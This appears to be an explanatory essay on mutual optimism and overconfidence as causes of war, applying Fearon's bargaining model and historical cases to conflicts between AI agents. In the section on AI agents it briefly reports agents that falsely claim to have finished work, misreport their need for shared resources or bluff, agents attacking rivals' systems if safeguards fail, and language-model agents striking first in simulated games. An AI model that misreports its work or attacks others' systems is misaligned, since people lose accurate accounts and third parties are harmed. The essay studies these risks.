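# Mutual optimism and overconfidence as causes of war among AI agents

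## How mutual optimism can lead to war

Mutual optimism occurs when two opponents each expect so much from fighting that no available settlement satisfies both. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the idea its best-known form in *The Causes of War* (1973). The American political scientist James Fearon examined its logic in a 1995 article that several later writers on conflict between AI systems take as their starting point. The opponents need not be human. The idea requires two parties, a prize both want, a way of fighting over it that causes losses, and two estimates of how the fight would end. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions with little supervision, could be one of the parties or supply one of the estimates.

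Blainey surveyed about three centuries of wars and found that leaders were typically optimistic when they began one. He traces war to diplomatic crises in which "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in a review for the Hoover Institution). The weaker side compromises when both sides agree on which is stronger, but when they disagree, neither will compromise, and fighting settles which was right. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, Lehmann notes that readers first considered this explanation heresy but that it has since won favour.

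### The puzzle and the bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides value, so whatever the outcome, both would have been better off agreeing to it at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated this waste as what a theory of war has to explain. He argued that showing that each side expects to gain from war is not enough, because a settlement could give each side its expected gain plus a share of what the fighting would have destroyed.

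Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 10 in costs. Both agree that A would win 70% of the time. Fighting is therefore worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B. A will do better than this under any division that gives it more than 60, and B under any division that gives it more than 20, so both prefer a division that gives A between 60 and 80 to war. This set of settlements is the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs.

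The range exists as long as fighting has costs and the two sides agree on the odds, even when one side is certain to lose. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that an opponent that is sure to lose can still impose costs, so the stronger side has reason to offer it something. If A were sure to win in the example, war would be worth 90 to A, and B might still get up to 10 in a settlement.

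The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold well enough. If a prize is hard to divide, the parties can make side payments, link it to other issues, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Fearon also assumes that there is one true probability of victory, but the two sides can hold different beliefs about it, which is how mutual optimism can arise.

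### How optimism closes the range

If A's estimate stays at 70% and B now puts its own chance of winning at 60%, A still wants at least 60 and B wants at least 60 − 10 = 50. These demands total 110, but the prize is 100, so no split satisfies both. If the cost of fighting rises to 20 each, the demands fall to 50 and 40. The two sides can then settle with 10 to spare, even though they disagree as much as before about who would win.

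For the general condition, let *p* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *r* be B's estimate of its own. Let *c* and *d* be the costs of fighting to A and B, and *V* the value of the prize. A demands at least *pV* − *c*, and B at least *rV* − *d*. No settlement satisfies both when these demands add up to more than *V*. Dividing by *V* and rearranging gives:

*p* + *r* − 1 > (*c* + *d*) / *V*

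The left side is the optimism gap. It is zero if there are no draws and the two sides agree on the odds, because A's chance of winning then equals B's chance of losing. The right side is the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize. The range disappears when the gap exceeds that share.

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Cost to each side | A's minimum | B's minimum | Optimism gap | Combined cost share | Can they settle? |
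|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 70% | 60% | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| 70% | 60% | 20 | 50 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 20 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |

The word "mutual" is a little misleading, because the gap depends only on the sum of the two estimates. One very optimistic side can be enough to prevent a settlement with a realistic opponent. If A's 70% is accurate, B's error alone produces the whole gap, and with costs of 10 each the range closes once B's estimate passes 50%. Pessimism narrows the gap. If A had put its own chance at 45%, B's 60% would have left a gap of only 0.05. The gap cannot exceed 1, so if the combined costs exceed the value of the whole prize, no pair of beliefs about victory can rule out a settlement.

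Optimism about the cost or length of a war raises a side's demands just as optimism about victory does. In the third row of the table, fighting actually costs each side 20 and a deal is possible. If both sides expect a short war that costs 10, they are in the second row's situation and cannot agree. Blainey similarly thought war likely when both sides expect to win easily, and unlikely when they expect victory only after long fighting. But if the two sides agree on who would win, underestimating the costs only narrows the range of deals both would accept, because any positive expected cost leaves some room for a deal.

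Slantchev's version of the condition, in which A may be either strong or weak, shows where a large gap might come from. Suppose A has a new weapon. If it works, A wins 80% of the time; if it fails, A wins 30% of the time. A is 80% sure that it works, and B thinks the chance is only 20%. A's overall estimate of victory is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, while B puts A's chances at 40% and its own at 60%, as in the earlier example. The optimism gap is the disagreement about the weapon (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) multiplied by the difference the weapon makes (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5). If a working weapon raised A's chances only to 60%, the same disagreement would produce a gap of 0.18, and at costs of 10 each the two sides could just about settle. On this account, untested technology is dangerous because it can greatly change a side's chances of winning while nobody has good evidence on how well it works.

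### Overconfidence, calibration and private information

An estimate of victory can be too high for different reasons. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate three faults that psychologists had often run together:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success too high. A student who believes she got five quiz answers right when she got three has overestimated her score.
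- Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others. A student who thinks his score was the best in the class, when half the class beat him, has overplaced himself.
- Overprecision is being too certain that one's estimate is right. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the ranges typically contain it less than half the time.

Victory in war depends on relative strength, so a general who overrates his own army and the enemy's by the same proportion may still have the odds about right. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores while wrongly believing that they did worse than others. Evidence of overestimation in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a side will overrate its chances against an opponent.

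Overprecision leads to mutual optimism less directly. Suppose A estimates from its intelligence that its forces are one unit stronger than B's, with a typical error of two units. If errors follow a bell curve and A has no other information, the chance that A is stronger is about 69%. If A wrongly believes that the typical error is one unit, it will put the chance at 84% on the same evidence. If A had estimated that its forces were weaker, the same mistake would have made it too pessimistic. Overprecision therefore makes a side too confident in whichever conclusion its evidence supports, and it produces mutual optimism only when each side's evidence favours that side.

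A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so one lost war does not show that an estimated 70% chance of winning was a mistake. Even a forecaster with a good record can be badly wrong in a particular crisis because the opponent knows something that the forecaster does not.

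Knowledge of that kind is private information, meaning something one side knows about its strength, costs or plans that the other does not. Leaders might also disagree about the odds because emotion biases them, and Blainey himself mostly explained optimism this way, by "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Military analysts might reach different conclusions because war is complicated and their reasoning is limited. Fearon argues that only private information can make fully rational opponents disagree. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. This assumes what economists call a common prior, meaning shared starting beliefs from which agents would differ only because they have seen different evidence.

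Private information alone does not fully explain how mutual optimism leads to war. A rational leader should realise that the other side has private information too, and so should doubt her own estimate. The two sides could also share what they know, agree on one estimate and find the bargaining range again. Fearon argues that they fail to do so because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength or its willingness to fight.

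### Wars that do not need optimism about victory

Fearon also thinks Blainey went too far in treating disagreement about relative strength as a necessary condition for war. In the first row of the table, both sides accept that A would win 70% of the time. Suppose A believes that fighting would cost B 30, but it would actually cost 10. A concludes that B would accept almost anything, and seizes 95 of the 100. B fights because it values war at 20 and has only 5 left. A bargaining range existed, but A missed it because it underestimated what B was willing to endure, which is a kind of optimism, though not about winning.

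Commitment problems are a separate cause of war, and they can operate even when both sides have every fact right. Suppose A's chance of winning is 70% this year and both sides know that it will fall to 30% next year. Fighting now is worth 60 to A. If A waits, B can reopen any earlier settlement next year and leave A with at most 40, since by then B would rather fight than concede more. B would promise not to, but nothing binds it to the promise, so A may attack while it still can. Better forecasts would not help here, because both sides' forecasts are already correct. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power like this one underlie several seemingly different commitment problems, including wars over first-strike advantages and over territory that affects future strength.

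### What war means between AI agents

War between AI agents covers both armed conflict in which such agents advise or decide and any contest between them in which both sides spend resources that a settlement would have saved. The second meaning is broader than everyday usage, but it closely follows Fearon's puzzle. Clifton applies a similar test in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), where conflict is costly if every party would have been better off with some other outcome. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also include the slow ruin of a shared resource, which can happen without anyone making a threat. Mutual optimism is less relevant to such cases because it explains why a party would reject a settlement and fight.

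AI agents that advise rival governments can contribute to mutual optimism. Hammond and colleagues describe military planning tools that Palantir has built on language models. Suppose two states dispute a strait, and each asks its own planning system how a clash would go. Neither system fires weapons, but its estimate influences the minimum terms its government will accept. If one system reports a 70% chance of victory and the other reports 60%, the governments may enter talks with incompatible demands, even if the leaders on both sides are cautious.

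Using AI as a weapon may also widen the gap, whether humans or AIs make the estimates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that more leaders in conflicts will believe that powerful AI can bring a decisive military advantage. In Slantchev's terms, that belief increases the difference between the world where the new weapon works and the world where it fails. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that AIs and humans may analyse the same information differently. He is discussing war between humans and AI systems, but the measurement problem would apply equally to two states with AI-run forces.

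In the other case, two companies' agents negotiate over a block of computing capacity worth $1 million. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* predicts that AI systems will bargain over computing capacity, among other things. Each agent can carry out a costly threat by starting a lawsuit, cutting off a service or, if its safeguards fail, attacking the other company's systems. If a fight would cost each company $100,000 and the agents put their own chances of winning at 70% and 60%, no deal will satisfy both, as in the dispute over the strait. Fearon noted the parallel with lawsuits, which economists had explained by the litigants' differing expectations of the trial. Agents in this position may also bluff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that claim to have finished work they did not finish, or that misreport how badly they need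 a shared resource.

AI need not make these problems worse. Hammond and colleagues suggest that sufficiently robust systems could take in more information than human decision-makers and give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty.

The evidence on how AI agents behave in such disputes comes from experiments and simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, studies leading models in simulated nuclear crises. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler game, in which language-model agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. In one condition, 65% of games ended in conflict. Wars in the basic version nearly always began at once, after an average of 0.02 peaceful periods. The agents' private reasoning in that version was split between attempts to keep the peace and arguments for striking first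 as a precaution. An agent that attacks as a precaution may fear its opponent and be unsure of winning, so a high rate of attack alone is not evidence of mutual optimism. Testing for mutual optimism requires a record of what each agent thought its chances were before it attacked.

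## What leaders expected before past wars

War plans, minutes, diplomats' reports and speeches record what human leaders thought their chances were. In *Causes of War*, the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera surveyed thirty wars, from ancient Greece to the Gulf War of 1991. He concluded that every major war since 1740 began with some unfounded optimism about which side was stronger. Blainey had similarly claimed, in a passage quoted in the Hoover Institution review, that before each war at least one nation "miscalculated its bargaining power".

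Both claims are weaker than a claim of mutual optimism, because either would be true if just one side had been slightly too hopeful. A side that overrates its chances by five percentage points will seldom create an optimism gap larger than the costs of fighting.

Van Evera distinguishes two errors. A side has an illusion of victory when it misjudges relative military strength, which side is more determined, or what allies will do. Before the war of 1792, French revolutionaries thought Prussia and Austria were close to collapse, while a Prussian leader advised officers not to buy too many horses because the war would be over by autumn. The day before he invaded Poland in 1939, Hitler still thought Poland's allies, Britain and France, would stay out. A side has an illusion of cheap war when it underestimates how much it will lose by fighting. Britain expected little resistance from the Boers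 of South Africa in 1899, and the war killed 22,000 British troops.

Leaders have not underestimated the losses before every war, and some have overestimated them. Underestimating losses also explains less by itself, because it still leaves a bargaining range when the two sides agree on who would win.

### Optimism on one side and on both

The clash between the United States and China in Korea in late 1950 is a fairly good example of mutual optimism. In October General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American-led forces, predicted "the greatest slaughter" if Chinese troops tried to reach Pyongyang. He dismissed a warning from China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, as blackmail, reasoning that Zhou must know how much stronger MacArthur's forces were. The same month Mao Zedong predicted that the war would probably be neither large nor long. Chinese armies then drove MacArthur back well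 past Pyongyang, and China lost 900,000 dead, by Van Evera's figure. MacArthur was optimistic about winning and Mao about the war's size and length, but either kind of optimism raises a side's demands. MacArthur's reasoning also shows how optimism can cause a warning that might have prevented a war to fail, because a commander who is sure he would win may assume that the enemy knows it too and must be bluffing.

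Russia was much more confident than Japan when the two went to war in 1904. Russia's minister of war, A. N. Kuropatkin, assured the Tsar that Russian forces would expel Japan from Manchuria and Korea, land in Japan and capture its emperor. The Russian military attaché in Tokyo reported that the Japanese army might need hundreds of years to acquire the moral foundations of even the weakest European force. Robert Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) cites evidence that the Japanese emperor's most trusted advisers had no confidence in the outcome. The Japanese army put the odds at fifty-fifty. The navy expected to lose half its forces and hoped to annihilate the Russian fleet with the other half.

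Japan's leaders soberly put their chance of winning at 50%, but Russia's estimate alone could have eliminated the bargaining range. Suppose, for illustration, that Russian leaders put their own chance at 90%. The optimism gap would then have been 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4, and no settlement could have satisfied both sides unless the combined costs of war were at least 40% of what was at stake.

The Russo-Japanese War probably had causes besides optimism about victory. *The Russo-Japanese War* (Vasquez and Owsiak, 2025) points to an obvious trade the two sides could have made during the crisis and treats the war as a failure of rational bargaining theory. Kuropatkin thought the Japanese "will not dare to fight", which may be part of the reason the two sides did not make the trade, since a government that expects its opponent to back down has little reason to offer anything. Jervis adds that Japan's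 military position was deteriorating. That gave Japan a reason to fight soon, whatever it thought of its chances.

The evidence on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is also one-sided. In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, the political scientist Dominic Johnson infers Russian overconfidence mostly from Russia's actions, such as its early attempt to seize Kyiv, and from how badly its plans turned out. He argues that Russia underestimated Ukraine's ability and will to resist, the sanctions, and foreign support for Ukraine. He does not discuss what Ukraine's leaders expected, so his account is not evidence that both sides were too optimistic.

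He also notes that many outside observers expected a quick Russian victory. This complicates his explanation that people systematically overrate their own side. Foreign observers had no army in the war to overrate, so part of the error probably came from evidence that misled both them and the Russians.

### The argument over 1914

Many of the best-known examples of false optimism come from the First World War. On 31 July 1914 the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin recorded that the Prussian general staff counted on conquering France in four weeks. Some Russian officers boasted that they would be in Berlin in six weeks. The French general staff expected a victory that would let France and its allies redraw the map of Europe, and Austria-Hungary and Russia each expected to defeat the other. By the 1980s most historians accepted that leaders had shared a "short-war illusion", a belief that the fighting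 would be brief and decisive.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, argues that newer evidence contradicts this for Germany, whose leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, doubts it of leaders on every side, and some of his best evidence is what governments did. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, kept his invasion out of the Netherlands so that Germany could still import supplies through Dutch territory if the war dragged on. In the first months of the war, the British Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before mid-1915. Even the idea that the war would be "over by Christmas" emerged after the fighting had started, as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

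Germany planned to defeat France within weeks, but its planners could aim for a quick victory without expecting one. The National Interest's *The Great War* explains that military professionals thought the war needed to be short because almost nobody outside Britain believed a long one could be won. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke, who had developed the plan, came to believe that the war would be long.

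Germany's civilian leader, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, may not have understood this. Ryan Easterday, a US naval officer, writes in The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* that Bethmann Hollweg expected three to four months of war, based on Germany's quick defeat of France in 1870–71 and the timetable the plan seemed to offer. If so, he treated the soldiers' least bad plan as a forecast. A government that asks an AI planning system for a way to win could make the same mistake.

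The newer evidence weakens the claim that leaders wrongly expected a short and easy war more than the claim that they were overconfident of winning, because a government can expect years of fighting and still expect to win. Morgan-Owen finds that British leaders thought a long war would probably be in Britain's interests. Britain and its allies also placed their hopes in one another. British observers counted on the Russian army to strike the decisive blow, while some in France and Russia thought British economic and naval pressure could end the war within four months.

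Germany's decision is harder to explain by optimism, since its planners knew that a long war favoured their enemies. Jervis thinks Germany and Austria-Hungary attacked largely because they believed events were moving against them. This explanation is closer to a commitment problem caused by shifting power, which can lead to war even if neither side overrates its chances.

### Fighting without expecting to win

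Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a stronger counterexample, because some of its leaders doubted that they could win. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, considered Japan's chances slim and predicted that the Americans would fight on after an early defeat. The Strategy Bridge article also quotes General Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister, who described the choice as "to close one's eyes, and jump". The navy minister was more hopeful, saying in September 1940 that Japan had a good chance if it aimed for a quick war. In Van Evera's summary, Japanese leaders were not confident of victory but saw some chance of it.

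Jervis agrees that Japan's leaders overestimated their chance of winning, because they wrongly believed that the United States would accept losing a limited war. But he argues that they did not need to expect victory to attack. To avoid war they would have had to give up their domination of China, which by their values amounted to sacrificing national survival.

In the bargaining model, a side with poor odds should accept poor terms. Suppose Japan put its chance of winning at 20% and the United States put its own at 95%. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, the optimism gap would be 0.15, less than the combined cost share of 0.2, so a settlement was possible. Japan would have accepted anything worth more than 10. If Japan's leaders valued the terms on offer at less than that, they would have fought despite their pessimism. In that case, the optimism that mattered may have been American.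 US officials underestimated Japanese forces and expected a quick, easy victory, so they had little reason to offer more.

Van Evera calls false optimism "nearly necessary" for war, but accepts that wars can start without it. Jervis lists reasons a state might fight even if it were certain to lose, including honour, domestic politics and a wish to show other countries that it does not give way, though he thinks examples are rare. He also suggests that leaders who see no acceptable peace may exaggerate their chances of victory, because winning would give them a way out. In that case the optimism would partly result from the pressure to fight, and correcting it might not have prevented war.

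### Problems with arguing from cases

A list of wars cannot show how much optimism raises the risk of war, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, 20 ended in war, and at least one side was too optimistic in 18 of those 20. The table shows two possibilities for the other 80.

| Peaceful crises with false optimism | Risk of war when there was false optimism | Risk of war when there was none |
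|---|---|---|
| 72 of 80 | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 24 of 80 | 18 of 42 (43%) | 2 of 58 (3%) |

Optimism makes no difference in the first row and a very large difference in the second. In both rows, a researcher who studied only the wars would find optimism in 18 out of 20 of them.

Van Evera admits that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime. From his general reading of history, he judges that it is much rarer then and that states at peace more often overrate their opponents, as Americans did in the 1950s when they feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. But most years of peace are a poor comparison because no one is close to fighting. Crises in which war was a real possibility but did not happen are more useful. He mentions one from 1938, when Britain gave way to Germany partly because British civilians exaggerated German air power. That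 fits his theory, but testing it would take many more such cases, and Jervis observes that historians and political scientists are drawn more to conflict than to peaceful relations. Statistical studies try to fill this gap for states. The gap is easier to avoid with AI agents in simulated crises, because an experimenter can ask every agent for its odds in every run, including the peaceful ones.

Hindsight causes a different problem. Jervis distinguishes between whether a belief turned out to be right and whether it was reasonable on the information available. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, was right about Hitler's intentions soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or reasoning than the officials who disagreed with him. Reasonable beliefs can also turn out to be wrong. If both sides in 100 wars correctly gave the stronger side a 70% chance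 of winning, about 30 favourites would still lose, and historians could find confident statements from all of them. Van Evera quotes the French who expected to crush Prussia in 1870 but not the Prussians, who won. Leaders who call victory certain should almost never lose, and his examples include many who did. But the examples can't show how often such certainty was mistaken, because they leave out the equally confident winners.

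Leaders also may not have believed what they said. The Kaiser was addressing departing troops in August 1914 when he promised that they would be home before the leaves fell. Saddam Hussein told the US ambassador in July 1990 that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle, but he would have said this to deter the United States whether or not he believed it. Confidential statements can mislead too. When the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung assured Stalin in 1950 that he was certain of success, he wanted Stalin's support for the invasion. Morgan-Owen cites the historian Stig Förster's argument that the German generals' high social position depended on their claim that they could deliver victories, which gave them a motive to sound confident even in private.

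Bethmann Hollweg's case shows how hard it can be to establish what a leader expected. Van Evera quotes him expecting a "brief storm", but he also made well-known gloomy predictions, and Jervis is unsure whether those were his considered view. Jervis also cites a quantitative analysis of internal memoranda from 1914 that found pessimism, though he has doubts about its methods. Some leaders may have had no clear view until after they acted, when they needed one that fit what they had done.

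Expensive preparations are harder to fake. A government certain of victory by Christmas would have had no reason to order warships for the following summer. The orders therefore show that British leaders took the possibility of a long war seriously, but not how likely they thought it was, since a prudent government might prepare for a long war even if it thought one unlikely.

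## Overconfidence in human judgments about fighting

Leaders on the eve of past wars seldom left enough explicit forecasts for anyone to check their calibration. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed serving officials to collect enough estimates to score. His respondents were 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly everyone attending the courses he worked with at four defence colleges. Each survey listed 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. Friedman scored the resulting 63,130 estimates.

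### How well officials judge uncertainty

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were at least as overconfident when making forecasts, and they were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

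The officials gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their excess certainty cancelled the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25.

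This is mostly overprecision, which makes a side too sure of whatever its evidence supports, including its own defeat. Another of Friedman's results is closer to mutual optimism. He wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one at random. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and thinks people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

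If two general staffs shared this bias and each asked, "Will we win?", their answers would add up to about 110%, an optimism gap of 0.1, even if neither staff had private information or flattered its own army. A gap that small eliminates the bargaining range only if the combined costs of fighting are below 10% of the prize, so in most wars it would matter only when added to other errors. A staff that asked instead whether the enemy would win would lean towards pessimism.

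These were quick survey answers, and most of the questions were about facts unrelated to the officials' own forces. Friedman treats the results as evidence about intuition. More deliberate work can produce different results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and found them underconfident. This does not contradict Friedman's result, since the same person could be overconfident in a survey and cautious in a report that superiors will read. Other studies that Friedman cites found mixed results in American intelligence, including 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation that were overconfident at first and improved over time.

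### Training people to be less certain

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence that took about two minutes. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have scored better with less certainty. Their estimates were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the 643 officials who did not read this. Their Brier scores were also better (0.274 against 0.291), almost entirely because their estimates were more cautious.

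The trained officials still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Friedman cites two longer courses that also improved accuracy: a one-hour online course for volunteers in a forecasting tournament and a set of six videos for intelligence analysts.

Becoming less certain can make a side that expects to lose more optimistic about winning. Friedman advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. Suppose the stronger side puts its chances of winning at 90% and the weaker side puts its own at 10%. If both follow the advice, their estimates become 60% and 40%, and the optimism gap stays at zero. If only the weaker side follows it, the estimates are 90% and 40%, and the gap rises to 0.3. The Canadian analysts' underconfidence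 could have the same effect in a country that was likely to lose.

### Expectations and attacks in a wargame

A 2006 wargame experiment comes closer to decisions about fighting. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and five colleagues had 200 volunteers play a computer game in pairs, each as the leader of a country in a dispute over diamonds. Before playing, the volunteers predicted their rank among all 200 players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who launched unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves about 60th on average, and those who avoided war about 75th. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

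A player who expects to come 60th expects to do better than about 70% of the others, and one who expects to come 75th expects to do better than about 63%. If players treated these figures as their chances against a random opponent, two typical attackers would have an optimism gap of about 0.4, and two typical peaceful players a gap of about 0.25. Optimism went with a higher risk of attack in this game, but the peaceful players were overconfident too and still avoided war.

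The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so it may not have caused the attacks. A competitive temperament, for example, could make someone both rate themselves highly and attack first. In a later simulated crisis, Johnson and McDermott (2012) found that people who were more confident in their choice of policy picked more aggressive policies. But conservatism, party affiliation and support for using force against Iraq and Iran also predicted aggression, so some participants may have already preferred force and then felt confident in the option they picked.

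### Why overconfidence might survive competition

If overconfidence leads to costly fights, competition might be expected to weed it out. Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler published an evolutionary model in 2011 in which it often does the reverse. The model works as follows:

1. Two rivals meet over a resource, and each can claim it or leave it.
2. Each judges the other's strength with some random error. An overconfident rival also adds a fixed amount to its own strength.
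3. Each claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger.
4. If only one claims, it takes the resource without a fight. If both claim, they fight, both pay a cost, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither claims, neither gets anything.
5. Rivals that do well leave more descendants, which inherit their level of confidence.

Suppose the resource is worth 10. One rival is one unit stronger than the other, and each is equally likely to be the stronger. Each misjudges the other's strength by two units and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. A rival that sees its own strength accurately claims the resource half the time, while one that overrates itself by four units always claims it. The table gives the average payoff to a rival of each type.

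| This rival | Its opponent | Payoff if a fight costs each side 4 | Payoff if it costs 8 | Payoff if it costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 2.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Overconfident | Accurate | 5.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Accurate | Overconfident | 0.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 1 | −3 | −11 |

With a cost of 4, overconfidence does better than accuracy against either kind of opponent, so it spreads until everyone has it. This leaves everyone worse off, because two overconfident rivals get 1 each, while two accurate ones would get 2.75 each. With a cost of 8, overconfidence does better only while enough opponents are accurate, and with a cost of 16 it never does. Johnson and Fowler similarly find that, in general, overconfidence does best when the resource is worth enough compared with the cost of competing for it, and that accuracy is stable only under limited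 conditions.

Overconfidence is advantageous here because opponents sometimes back down from fights they would have won. If rivals knew each other's strength exactly, the weaker one would gain nothing by making a claim, since the stronger one would always fight and win. Very large overconfidence does badly in a population with widely varying strengths, because it leads to fights against opponents too strong to misjudge the situation.

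*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) reached a similar result by simulating 50 competing states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state saw its neighbours' resources accurately but multiplied its own by a confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 thought it was twice as strong as it was. In each round, it attacked the neighbour it had the best chance of beating, if it put that chance above 50%. The winner took a province. Overconfident states came to dominate under all 162 combinations of settings the researchers tried, but moderately overconfident states did better than extremely overconfident ones.

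Many overconfident states were destroyed, but because they fought so often, a few won several early wars and became large enough to keep winning. Overconfident states also tended to attack weak neighbours at the same time as other states did, which forced the victims to divide their forces. The researchers then added losses from fighting for both sides, and the advantage of overconfidence shrank as those losses rose.

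Neither model lets the rivals negotiate a division. In the main version of the simulation, war also wastes nothing, since the loser gives up a province and the winner gains one. A settlement would therefore save nothing, so Fearon's puzzle does not arise. The models give a reason why overconfident decision-makers might be common, but they do not show that such people would fail to reach a deal.

### Whether the belief itself has to be wrong

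In both models, a rival decides whether to fight by judging whether it is likely to win, without weighing the prize against the losses from fighting. When the prize is large, that rule is too cautious, and overconfidence compensates for it. A rival with accurate beliefs could do equally well by claiming the prize whenever the expected gain was worth the risk. How much bias is useful therefore depends on the decision rule. Consistent with this interpretation, Johnson and colleagues found that underconfident states did best when states were willing to attack at worse than even odds.

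Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) make a related criticism in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*. They distinguish cognitive biases from outcome biases and argue that only cognitive biases can be optimal. They suggest that a theory explaining a false belief may need to account for the limits of the mechanism that turns beliefs into behaviour. Johnson and colleagues argue in their defence that overrating oneself by a fixed amount is a simple, fast rule that needs less information than a full calculation of risks.

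Deceiving others could also bring some of the same benefits without self-deception. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) model overconfidence and bluffing separately in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*. They describe bluffing as a clear but risky advantage and note that overconfidence may harm the overconfident person. A bluffer who knows it is weak can still withdraw when an opponent calls the bluff.

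Some critics doubt that the evidence fits the theory. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that empirical evidence counts against the related idea that people are optimistic because missing an opportunity was worse for our ancestors than trying and failing. In the commentary *Not so positive illusions*, Roese calls the evidence for flattering self-beliefs "quite mixed" and suggests that explaining their evolution may be premature. Friedman's survey does not settle this, because being too sure about world affairs is different from thinking too highly of oneself.

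### Which assumptions would hold for AI agents

Selection by results is the assumption most likely to carry over to AI agents. Developers and customers keep agents that perform well, and they can copy a successful agent at once. Johnson and colleagues expected that letting states copy successful rivals would make overconfidence spread faster. A company that tested 100 negotiating agents and kept the highest earner might choose one that had started many bad fights and been lucky.

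The cost of fighting affects which agents are selected only if the people choosing between them include it. If a company scores its agents on the prizes they win while its legal department pays for the lawsuits, it selects agents as if fights were nearly free, which is the condition that favours overconfidence most. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about political leaders, who often don't bear the losses from the wars they start. Scoring agents on their winnings minus the cost of fighting would remove much of the advantage of overconfidence.

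The decision rule is less likely to carry over to AI agents. A developer can have an agent estimate its chances of winning, score those estimates for accuracy, and have the agent separately weigh what it could gain against what it could lose. Competition might then make the agent bolder without making it overestimate its chances. This safeguard is missing if the developer rewards only the final result, because an agent that overestimates its chances can behave the same way as one that is more willing to take risks.

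The models also assume that opponents cannot recognise overconfidence. In a market where agents meet repeatedly, opponents could record which agents claim more than they can win, and stop giving way to them when the odds of winning are good. Overconfident agents that meet an opponent only once, or can change their names, would be harder to identify.

### Confidence after the decision

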